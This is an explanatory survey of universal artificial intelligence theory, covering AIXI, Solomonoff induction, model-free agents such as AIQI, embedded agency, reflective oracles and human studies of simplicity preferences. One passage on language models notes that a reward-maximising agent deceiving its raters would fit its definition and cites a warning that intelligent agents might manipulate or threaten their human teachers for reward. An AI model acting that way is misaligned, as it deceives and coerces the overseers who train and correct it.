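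Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, use one network, the generator, to write programs and train another, the learner, on their outputs. The generator earns a reward for programs whose outputs would move the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been changing. The researchers decided against rewarding difficulty because a program can make any sequence hard to predict by adding random bytes. As they increased the computing power, the learner's loss on text, images, speech and music fell along a predictable curve, although it had never trained on any of them. Apart from these tests, they used natural data (text and DNA) only to choose settings such as the learning rate. Networks trained on programs from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly.

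So it matters a great deal which programs a network is given first. This is consistent with Solomonoff's theory, because changing how often different programs come up is equivalent to choosing another reference machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved this equivalence under mild conditions, one of which is that every program must have some chance of coming up.

A network with a low average loss can still predict very badly in rare environments. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose total log loss, averaged over all environments, is slightly higher than the ideal mixture's. Suppose this excess is 0.001 bits, and take a sequence that has a 30-bit program and an opening that appears about once in a billion samples from the mixture. After this opening, the predictor could assign a probability of 50% to each of the next million symbols. This would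 add at most a million bits of loss on that sequence, but only about 0.001 bits to the average. The ideal predictor would make at most about 30 wrong guesses on the same sequence. Li and Teng prove that in the worst case the extra error grows as 2^K, where K is the complexity of the environment, and that infinitely many environments reach this bound. The error shrinks if a rare environment makes up a larger share of the training data, which is a reason to create synthetic data for important but unusual tasks.

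### Fast predictors for repetitive sequences

A fast predictor can guarantee few mistakes only on a narrower class of sequences. The diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor does well on every computable sequence, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that any computable predictor can do arbitrarily worse than another that takes about the same time to compute. Designers therefore have to choose which sequences their predictor will handle well.

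Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, focuses on highly repetitive sequences and measures a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest straight-line program that produces it. A straight-line program is a list of rules, each of which builds a new piece by joining earlier ones. For example, the Thue-Morse sequence (0110100110010110...) starts with 0 and repeatedly adds a copy of itself with the 0s and 1s swapped. Twenty doublings give more than a million symbols but need only about 40 rules, because each doubling takes one rule for the sequence and one for its swapped copy.

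A simpler algorithm from the same paper uses this structure to make predictions. It stores every distinct block of two symbols, then every distinct block of four as a pair of stored blocks, and so on. To predict the next symbol, it finds the stored blocks that match the current unfinished one and picks the most common continuation. The Thue-Morse sequence divides into only two distinct blocks of each size, so the algorithm stores very little.

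Kosoy's main algorithm makes at most about m log n mistakes, up to a constant factor, where m is the number of rules and n is the length of the sequence. For a million symbols of the Thue-Morse sequence, the bound is 800 times that constant. On highly compressible sequences, the algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the sequence. But it does well only on sequences with this kind of repetition. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but nobody has found any such repetition in them, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them.

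### Predicting returns instead of planning

An agent that plans with a learned model can end up choosing exactly the actions the model is wrong about. Suwandi gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, 20 times and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. The chance of receiving 1 is one half, except after twenty As, when it is one quarter. The learned model is correct for every other sequence but predicts a chance of three quarters after twenty As. If the training data come from random actions, this sequence appears about once in a million attempts, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. But a planner that uses the model will choose twenty As every time.

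Some newer agents don't search through possible futures. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment. For each possible action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Improving one action at a time can be enough, because if an agent can never gain by changing a single action and then carrying on as usual, its whole policy is already the best available.

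*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the model of the environment too. Its agent, AIQI, directly predicts the return (the discounted sum of future rewards) from each action it could take now. It usually picks the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally picks one at random to keep learning about all of them. AIQI cannot check a prediction about the next 66 steps until those steps are over, so it uses many predictors in turn. This way, the result of each predictor's last prediction is available before it makes another.

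Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected return eventually comes within any chosen distance ε of the best still available, and stays there. For example, if ε is 0.1 and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, AIQI can meet their conditions with one random action in every 1,000 steps and 104 predictors that each look 66 steps ahead. AIXI has no such guarantee, because no deterministic agent can meet this standard for ε below one quarter. AIQI's guarantee, like those for Thompson sampling and BayesExp, still holds if the agent falls into a trap.

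The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own returns. This requirement is circular because those returns depend on what AIQI predicts. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. This form of AIQI is therefore no more computable than AIXI, and a practical version has to use an ordinary predictor.

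The original proof that Self-AIXI is optimal relied on assumptions that nobody had justified. Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI, with some random exploration added, also comes within a small margin of the best available return.

AIQI has no model of the environment, so it learns less than AIXI from watching others. Suppose it studies the games of a chess player who always follows a strong opening move with a blunder. It will learn that the opening move leads to defeat, because it predicts returns under that player's habits. AIXI could use the same games to learn the rules and then work out that the move is good. Kim and Lee prove that in some environments AIXI can learn to act optimally from another agent's history but AIQI cannot.

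### Language models as approximations

Some researchers who study AIXI regard large language models as the best approximation of it so far. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn a new task from examples in a prompt may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. The training is similar, since developers train a language model on text from a huge variety of sources to predict the next piece of text with the lowest possible log loss. The results on Self-AIXI and AIQI strengthen the case, because they suggest that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. However, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

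This is plausible as a claim about prediction, but it is not very informative on its own because, as Sterkenburg observed, any computable forecaster, including a language model, approximates M for some choice of machine and time limit. A language model's implicit prior also comes from what people have written rather than from the lengths of programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues count this as an advantage, because human text fits the tasks that people care about. But it means that a language model could be very useful and still be far from M on any reference machine chosen in advance.

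The claim is weaker for action. AIXI treats its actions as inputs, so it doesn't use them as evidence about which environment it is in. A model trained on transcripts predicts actions and responses together, and an action in a transcript can be evidence of what the person who took it knew. If doctors gave a drug only to patients they could see were dying, a model trained on their notes might predict death whenever it prescribed the drug itself. Suwandi cites a 2025 result by Wyeth and Hutter that even a universal predictor of such joint histories may not have the guarantees of AIXI's mixture environment.

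Critics also object that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers train their systems to solve. AIXI's goal is to collect rewards, which it receives throughout its life. Developers use rewards during training to show a model what behaviour they want, usually on separate tasks short enough to judge. The model can then work without receiving any reward. If it learned to get high scores by deceiving its raters, its developers would consider the training a failure, but an agent like AIXI that deceived people for reward would be doing what its definition requires. Hutter warned in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward.

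Defenders of the comparison expect trained agents to become more like AIXI as they take on longer tasks and keep learning while they work. That may happen, but nobody has proved it, and developers have a reason to keep using tasks whose results they can check. The objection concerns only the goal, so it doesn't affect the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor. For now, the evidence supports calling language models rough approximations of AIXI's predictor, with a prior learned from human writing, but not of AIXI as a whole.

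## Agents that are part of the world they predict

AIXI's equation separates the agent from its environment, and only actions and percepts pass between them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. The programs that AIXI considers likewise receive its actions as input, but none can alter how AIXI chooses those actions. Critics call this assumption Cartesian, after René Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

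An agent that someone built would be an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it predicts. Its decisions would come from a computer that could overheat, lose power or be upgraded.

AIXI cannot learn that it is part of the world it predicts, because none of its hypotheses describes such a world. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program that described a world containing AIXI would have to compute AIXI's choices, which no program can do. The same is true of a world containing another AIXI. If two AIXIs met, each could find programs that matched the other's behaviour so far, but none that would match it in every situation.

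Computable approximations of AIXI also can't consider exact models of themselves. For example, an agent that runs every program of up to 20 bits for 1,000 steps each needs more than a billion steps per decision, so none of the programs it considers can run for as long as it does. It could still have a rough model of itself, and people also have only rough models of themselves.

### The anvil problem

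In 2014, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it just to see what would happen, and he responded to several proposals for preventing this.

One proposal is to point sensors at the agent's hardware, such as a scanner that reports the state of each transistor. Bensinger replied that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's readings, but would still have no hypothesis in which damage to the transistors changes how it makes decisions.

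Another option is to train the agent with small punishments, for example whenever its robot body nears a cliff. But the agent might notice that the punishments come only when a trainer's hand moves towards a button, and return to the cliff once the trainer has left. Small punishments also do not rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.

A third approach is to rely on the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop printing, which designers can interpret as death. Bensinger compared AIXI to someone who has had a series of strange accidents with a toaster and expects the next attempt to cause another injury, but not to end the universe. The comparison probably goes too far, since programs that stop can have considerable weight. But each step that AIXI survives is evidence against them, so it comes to expect that its usual behaviour is safe, whatever the real risk. It may still expect other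 actions to kill it, but whether it expects this of dropping an anvil on itself depends on its prior.

According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter replies that an agent learns about its body by watching itself act. When it writes on paper, its camera shows the hand and the pen, so it can model all its hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices. Hutter adds that for most of history people believed in a soul separate from the body, and mostly managed well.

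Pain may explain much of how people survive despite mistaken views of their own minds. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even when they know they have bodies. This suggests that an agent with a similarly mistaken view can survive if it has built-in warnings. For AIXI, those warnings would have to come through the reward.

Wyeth's own defence changes how AIXI treats past actions that it would not have chosen. Ordinarily, AIXI would treat them as if someone else had chosen them, so the actions themselves would not be evidence about its environment. Wyeth's version ignores the record of its actions and recalculates what it would have done at each step.

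Suppose this agent decides to raise its robot arm, but engineers apply a small voltage to its processor and the arm drops. The agent takes for granted that it chose to raise the arm, so it has to explain the drop by a rule about the world in which a voltage on that chip changes what the arm does. After enough harmless experiments, the simplest explanation also predicts that crushing the chip would permanently end the agent's control of the arm. The agent then has a reason to avoid the anvil, even though it never believes that its decisions come from the chip.

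Wyeth proved that for any computable form of tampering, the modified agent receives the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary AIXI in an environment with the tampering built in. It therefore handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its world. But it can learn about the danger only if engineers tamper gently before it has access to something that could destroy it, such as an anvil. The proof also assumes that the agent can calculate exactly what it would have chosen, which no real machine can do.

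### Predicting its own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to make it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior M to the whole history, as if a single program had produced both the actions and the percepts, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

M's usual guarantees do not cover this case, because joint AIXI's actions do not come from any program in its mixture. So Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

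Their negative results use an environment in which every percept repeats the action, so sending a 1 returns a 1. A person would see this rule almost at once, but on some sequence of actions M never becomes reliably confident of it. The probability M gives to the correct percept falls short of one by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, and the product of these probabilities shrinks to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture takes the actions as given and includes the rule, so it learns the rule whatever the actions are.

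Solomonoff's rescaling, which makes the probabilities add up to one, repairs this failure. After rescaling, M learns to predict every deterministic environment that never stops responding, even if an adversary picks the actions. M therefore failed in the copying example because it kept assigning probability to the output stopping, while assigning little probability to the wrong percept.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Their negative results depend on the adversary. The troublesome sequence of actions is uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce it. So nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to act well in ordinary environments.

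### Two agents that model each other

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a similar problem in 1993. They proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some positive probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. The players then end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on the players' beliefs a "grain of truth", and it is hard to meet when the players can consider many strategies.

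If two players consider only a few strategies, it is easy for each to have considered the one the other will use. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that Ann and Bob play it repeatedly, and each considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. If Ann is sure that Bob will first defect in round 10, her best reply is to defect from round 9 on. That strategy is of the same kind, so Bob has already considered it.

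Suppose that Ann considers every computable strategy Bob might use, and Bob does the same for Ann. Ann's best reply may then be uncomputable, and so missing from Bob's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why Bob cannot solve this by adding her reply to his list. Adding it would change Bob's beliefs and perhaps his best strategy, which might then be missing from Ann's list. If Ann added Bob's new strategy, her best reply could change again. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best replies of agents who consider every strategy in the set.

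### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle, the imaginary device mentioned earlier, solves this problem. It answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

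Random answers get around the diagonal argument. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then prints 1 exactly when the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never print 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and the rules permit a random answer in that case.

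An agent can estimate any such probability as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle about different values of p. Ten questions narrow it down to a range about a thousandth wide. Neither agent has to simulate the other, so they avoid an endless regress in which Ann simulates Bob simulating Ann. An agent can also ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected reward, and follow the oracle's random answer if the expected rewards are equal.

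Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 and proved that they exist, but did not show how to compute one. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one is limit-computable. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended this construction and used it to solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The strategies that programs can follow with a shared reflective oracle include every computable strategy, as well as best replies for players who are uncertain which strategies in this class the others are using.

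Bayesian players with such beliefs who know the rules of a repeated game therefore end up close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the players care almost entirely about the current round, each ends up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best strategy that involves no randomness. In this case both actions are equally good, and each player chooses between them using the oracle's random answers.

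Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who do not know the rules, or even that other players exist. If these players use Thompson sampling, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each player is within that margin of its best reply approaches one over time.

The main weakness is that all the players must share one oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that people use the same one, though they speculate that members of a common culture might share something similar. Wyeth and Hutter add that AIXI with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about agents that improve themselves.

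### Agents that treat their choices as evidence

These agents can model one another, but they still keep their own decisions separate from their model of the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Each of their agents considers hypotheses about the whole universe, which are programs that generate its own actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on both, so its own choice can be evidence about what other agents will do.

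This matters most when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks the other player has a 90% chance of making the same choice it does, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7.

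Many decision theorists would object that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and that defecting is better whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this treats the choice as an intervention from outside the universe, when the agent's deliberation is part of it. An agent that ignored the link between the two choices would predict its copy less accurately. But treating actions as evidence can mislead. In the earlier example of the doctors' notes, it does so because the model's own prescription does not reflect the doctors' knowledge. The copies' choices, by contrast, match because the same program makes both. Actions are therefore reliable evidence only if the agent's choice comes from the process that created the link.

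A preference for short programs makes links between an agent and its environment more likely. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always contains some of these links, whichever reference machine defines it.

Agents like these need a grain of truth about universes that contain them. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide it, and also construct an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers queries about the predictions of the agents' own mixture, which includes programs that query the inductor. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not require made-up probabilities for programs that never give an answer. However, all the agents must share the same prior, and each can query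 the inductor only a limited number of times per action, so no agent can plan infinitely far ahead.

In both versions, each agent's policy eventually becomes close to the best according to its own beliefs. With the new device, this requires the agents to plan further and further ahead, with smaller and smaller errors. Their beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes. An embedded agent might even treat a departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, and so never depart from it. On some reference machines, agents that always plan a fixed number of steps ahead never even reach the policy that is best according to their own beliefs. This result applies to Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead, and refutes a conjecture by its designers.

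### How many steps people think ahead of each other

People are embedded agents and seem to know it. They see others die or lose their memory after a head injury, and conclude that the same could happen to them. Bensinger argued that AIXI cannot reason this way because it does not regard itself as one mind among many.

When people reason about what others are thinking, however, they usually stop after a few steps. Economists measure this with number-guessing games. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects everyone else to pick at random, for an average of about 50, should pick 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on down to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. In the level-k model, a level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, a level-1 player responds to level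 0, and a level-2 player responds to level 1.

Rosemarie Nagel published the classic experiment in 1995, with groups of 15 to 18 people who played for a cash prize. The average first guess was about 37, many guesses were close to 33 or 22, and very few were near 0. When the target was half the average, the average guess was 27. Guesses fell over four rounds, but Nagel found little sign that players were reasoning more deeply. They were mostly responding to the previous round's average.

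A single guess is weak evidence of how someone thinks, since a person might pick 33 for many reasons. In 2006 Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford reported an experiment in which 88 people each played 16 different two-person guessing games. They designed the games so that each level of reasoning would produce its own pattern of guesses. For 43 players, one rule predicted the exact guess in at least seven games. Of these players, 20 fitted level 1, 12 fitted level 2, three fitted level 3, and eight fitted the equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify.

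The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, assumes that players expect the others to be a mixture of people who take fewer steps of reasoning than they do. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, and an average of about 1.5 steps fitted the data from many games. At that average, about 22% of people would take no steps, 33% one, 25% two, and 19% three or more. A two-step thinker in the guessing game then expects 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to pick 33, and so picks about 27 instead of 22.

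Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game in 2012 to make this kind of reasoning as easy as possible. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one shekel less than the other player. The obvious request is 20, and each step of reasoning lowers it by one. Of 108 students, 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19, which is one to three steps of reasoning. In equilibrium, half the requests would be for 15 or 16, but only 7% of the students chose either.

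A player in these experiments should think only one step further than the others, so the results do not show the most steps people can manage. In Nagel's game, two thirds of the average was about 24, so a guess of 22 was nearly perfect and a guess of 0 was far off. A Bayesian agent that had learned how such groups behave would guess about 24. People who fell short of this ideal misjudged the group, some by thinking too many steps ahead.

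People may also treat their own choices as evidence about others. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which students played the prisoner's dilemma for money, each time against a different person. The cooperation rate was 3% when students knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know. An agent that treated its choice as evidence would show the same pattern, since its choice would provide no further evidence once it knew what the other player had done. But the students may instead have failed to think through what they would do in each case.

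## How people infer patterns

Like AIXI, people tend to prefer simple explanations. Psychologists have studied how strong this preference is, what people find simple, and whether the preference helps them. Their results allow a rough comparison between human inference and the universal prior.

### The case for a simplicity principle

Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, argued that a single principle, a preference for simplicity, might explain much of perception, learning and reasoning. Infinitely many patterns fit any set of observations, and on their account the mind picks the one that gives the observations the shortest description. The physicist Ernst Mach had proposed something similar, but nobody could state it exactly until Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin defined complexity by program length.

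The minimum description length rule prefers the shortest description, counting both the pattern and whatever the pattern leaves open. It can choose between explanations that seem equally simple. Suppose someone sees a small ellipse. It could be a small ellipse facing them or a much longer one seen at a steep slant. The longer ellipse produces this image only at a very precise angle, and specifying that angle takes extra bits. The rule therefore favors the ellipse facing the viewer, which is also the one people see.

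Chater and Vitányi drew on evidence from many areas. People find patterns with short descriptions easier to pick out from noise and to remember, and judge them to be less random. In 2000 Jacob Feldman found that the length of the shortest formula, such as "A and (B or C)", that defines a category closely predicts how quickly people learn the category.

They also identified two difficulties in testing the principle. First, the length of a description depends on how the mind represents things, and the invariance theorem is little help with the short sequences used in experiments. Second, people may prefer the simplest pattern they can find and still miss a simpler one. A researcher whose prediction fails can therefore blame either the representation or the search. To test the principle properly, researchers have to choose the language of description before they see the results.

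Chater and Vitányi's principle also selects a single best pattern, while Solomonoff's predictor averages over all the patterns that fit. Evidence that people prefer simple patterns does not show whether they choose one pattern or average over many.

### Compression in memory

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for the "language of thought" hypothesis, which holds that people think in an internal language with basic concepts and rules for combining them. Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) defined such a language for sequences of two tones, A and B, in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*. Its basic instructions are to stay on the same tone or switch to the other one. Any group of instructions can repeat, and repetitions can contain other repetitions, so AABAAB becomes two rounds of "two the same, then a change".

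A sequence's complexity depends on its shortest expression in this language. Each instruction in that expression adds a fixed amount, and each repetition adds the number of digits in its repeat count. The length of the sequence therefore matters very little. For example, AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have the same complexity.

The group had first developed the language for a different task, in which people followed a dot around the eight corners of an octagon. For the tones, they removed the instructions that make no sense with only two positions. Reusing the language in this way gave them little room to adjust it to fit the new results.

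In the first experiment, people rated the complexity of ten 16-tone sequences, then listened to each one many times and tried to detect occasional wrong tones. Complexity in the language had a correlation of 0.94 with the average rating and 0.98 with speed and accuracy in detecting wrong tones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. At the highest level of complexity, people caught only 41% of the wrong tones. The language gives the same complexity to every sequence that alternates between equal runs of As and Bs, whether the runs are one tone long or eight. As it predicts, the length of the runs made no further difference to performance.

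People could do part of this task without a language, by learning how often each tone follows the other, so Planton and colleagues also measured how surprising each wrong tone would be to someone who tracked only those frequencies. With 16 tones, surprise added little once they accounted for complexity. With 12 tones, the correlations with complexity fell to just over 0.6. With eight, both complexity and surprise helped predict performance, and with six only surprise did. The researchers had expected this, because people can store about four to seven items without compressing them.

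The language also made some wrong predictions. For example, ABBAABABBAAB is just six tones played twice, but people found it harder than predicted, both in their ratings and in detecting wrong tones.

After hearing any 16-tone sequence several times, an ideal predictor with perfect memory could predict the remaining tones almost perfectly by copying the earlier ones, however irregular the sequence was. It would therefore notice nearly every wrong tone. People in these experiments missed more than half of the wrong tones in the hardest sequences because they had to keep the sequence in mind. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people compress what they store, but weaker evidence that they think simple patterns are more probable. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues have since studied the same kind of compression in the brain (*Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound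 sequences in human memory*, 2023).

Other researchers have compared people with the universal prior more directly. According to Planton and colleagues, Nicolas Gauvrit, Hector Zenil and others estimated the complexity of short sequences from the probability that a universal machine prints them. The estimates appeared to predict people's biases when they judge how random a pattern is or try to produce a random one. But on this measure a longer sequence is always more complex, even if it has only one more item. In Planton and colleagues' language, most differences in length don't affect complexity, and the language fitted their results better than six earlier measures of complexity.

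### Weighing explanations

In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (2025), Piasini, Liu and colleagues tested whether, and how strongly, people favor simpler explanations. Participants saw two shapes, such as a point and a line, and ten dots scattered around a hidden position on one of them. They then decided which shape contained the hidden position. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds.

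An ideal observer favours the simpler shape even if both are equally likely at first. Suppose one seed lands equally far from a point and from the middle of a line, and the line is four times as long as the standard deviation of the scatter. The nearest position on the line fits the seed as well as the point does, but the flower could have been anywhere on the line, and the other positions fit less well. Averaged over the whole line, the fit is about 60% as good as the point's, so the point has a probability of about 63%. An observer who compared only the best fits would give each shape 50%.

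This resembles the averaging in Solomonoff's predictor. A program that describes one position on the line needs extra bits to specify the position, so each position gets only a small share of the weight.

Mathematically, four separate features make a shape more complex in this sense. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and studied each feature with a different pair of shapes, testing about 50 people per pair and 202 in total. *How Occam's Razor Guides Human Inference* (2022), an earlier version of the study, lists the fourth feature, later termed "robustness", as curvature. The numbers below are average sensitivities to each feature. An ideal observer would score 1 on each, and someone who only compared the best fits would score 0.

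| Feature | Counts against a shape if | Asked which shape the dots came from | Asked which shape was nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | it has more dimensions, like a line compared with a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | its best-fitting position is at one end | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | it is longer | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Curvature | it bends away from the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People were sensitive to all four features, but they greatly overweighted dimensionality and almost ignored volume. Those whose sensitivity was further from the ideal tended to make more mistakes, especially for dimensionality and curvature.

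The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 201 other people only had to say which shape was nearest to the centre of the dots. Simplicity is irrelevant to that question, but people showed much the same preferences. Neural networks trained on the same task showed almost none. The comparison shows that people's preferences did not come from the instructions. It does not prove that people could never drop them, because the networks had extensive training with correct answers, while people had only a short practice session.

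Piasini and colleagues suggest that people give less weight to features that are hard to compute. But they pointed out to a reviewer that volume in this task depends only on the length of the line, which is easy to see, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Another reviewer objected that the study used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that the boundary and curvature penalties also depend on where the dots fall, so those penalties took many different values.

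In other situations people ignore complexity. *Humans neglect complexity in predictive model selection* reports experiments in which people chose between predictive models and could see the data behind each one. They often preferred models that overfit, meaning the models matched accidental details of the data that will not recur. A close fit may be more persuasive when people can see it. An ideal reasoner would treat explanation and prediction alike, because in Solomonoff's theory a good explanation is one that predicts well.

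In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked what people use simplicity for. In two preregistered studies of 233 people each, participants read about an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms, or two diseases had each caused one. The one-disease explanation is simpler because it involves fewer unexplained causes.

In the first study, people who estimated probabilities rated the single disease about 35 points higher than the pair, on a scale from 0 to 100. They had no figures to work from, so they also had to guess how common the diseases were and how often they caused the symptoms. Simplicity influenced both guesses. On average, they guessed that 33% of aliens would have the single disease and 23% the pair. They put the chance of both symptoms at 81% with the single disease and 66% with the pair. After the researchers allowed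 for these guesses, simplicity still made a difference of about 28 points.

In the second study, other participants received these figures from the first group's answers. Simplicity still shifted their probability estimates, but only by about 13 points. This suggests that people use simplicity partly as a substitute for probabilities that are hard to work out. Simplicity's effect on how satisfying people found each explanation hardly changed, so they also seem to value it for other reasons.

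A Bayesian reasoner can use simplicity to set the prior, but once the prior and the likelihoods are known, simplicity should have no further effect. The 13 points that remained therefore look like counting simplicity twice. Favoring simplicity might still help someone who doesn't know these probabilities or often makes mistakes in combining them.

### Finding the rule

In these studies, people chose between explanations they were given, but usually they have to come up with one themselves. In one version of this problem, which psychologists call program induction, people work out a rule from examples of what it does.

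In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave people puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result. One rule is to count the objects of each kind and return the most common one.

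The researchers recruited 95 people online and gave each of them ten puzzles from a set of 40, with three attempts at each. The average success rate per puzzle was 83.8%, and the lowest was 38.1%. People took about three minutes per puzzle and made their first move after an average of 36 seconds. Countless rules fit the few examples in each puzzle, so people's success is good evidence that they start with strong and useful expectations about the rule. The 40 puzzles all had fairly small grids, so the success rate may not apply to the whole collection they came from.

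Participants also described each rule in words. Puzzles with longer descriptions had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.50. A preference for short programs would produce this pattern, but the average length included descriptions by people who had failed, and they may have used more words because they had not understood the rule. Puzzles that involved flips, rotations or logic tended to be the hardest, and simple changes of colour were easier. Program length would be a poor guide to these differences, because a computer can flip a grid with a single instruction.

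In *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, Rubino, Dayan and Wu (2026) used mazes with a hidden path to study how people search for patterns. At each step, the player guessed whether the path went left, right or up, and lost a life if the guess was wrong. Each path had 32 moves, built from two four-move blocks arranged in a pattern such as ABABABAB.

In the first experiment, 66 people learned about the blocks in advance. They guessed correctly 74% of the time with no time limit and 69% with 20 seconds per maze. In the second, 59 people who knew nothing about the blocks guessed correctly 72% of the time, about the same as the first group did with no time limit.

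The researchers then compared several measures of how simple a path was. The best predictor of accuracy was a count of the repeated and mirrored fragments in the sequence, at every length. This count did better than the length of the shortest description in Planton and colleagues' language, a standard compression algorithm, and two other measures. After AABAB, for example, adding another A gives a count of 7 and adding a B gives 6. People asked to choose the next block tended to pick the one that gave the higher count.

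People can notice a repeated fragment without finding the shortest description of the whole path. That would explain why time pressure reduced accuracy but did not weaken the preference for simple arrangements of blocks. People also chose faster when they picked the simpler option. The maze results may differ from those of the tone experiments because Planton and colleagues' participants heard one sequence over and over, which gave them time to find a compact description, while the maze players had to predict each path as they went along.

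A third experiment, with 60 people, used paths without blocks. Each move followed the others about as often as before, but the paths had no larger structure. People still expected repeated and mirrored fragments. This expectation weakened during each maze but persisted across 20 mazes that gave it no support. Their accuracy was 58%, worse than that of a simulated player that knew only how often each move followed another. The expectation doesn't explain the low accuracy, since people who held it more strongly did about as well as the rest. Rubino and colleagues conclude that it is a habit people brought to the mazes rather than learned from them.

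People also build explanations from parts they have already made. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, using Lightbot, a game in which the player writes a program that makes a robot walk across a grid and switch on lights. Players can define subroutines, groups of instructions that the program can reuse. In one task, a program without subroutines needs 18 instructions. Putting "walk, walk, walk, light" into a subroutine and calling it three times reduces this to 13.

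The researchers analysed programs by 171 people with little or no programming experience, who earned more money for shorter programs. People tended to write short programs, but they reused subroutines more than minimum description length predicts. Among programs of the same length, they preferred those that called one subroutine many times. In one task, a common program of this kind was longer than a rarer one that used more subroutines but called each one less often.

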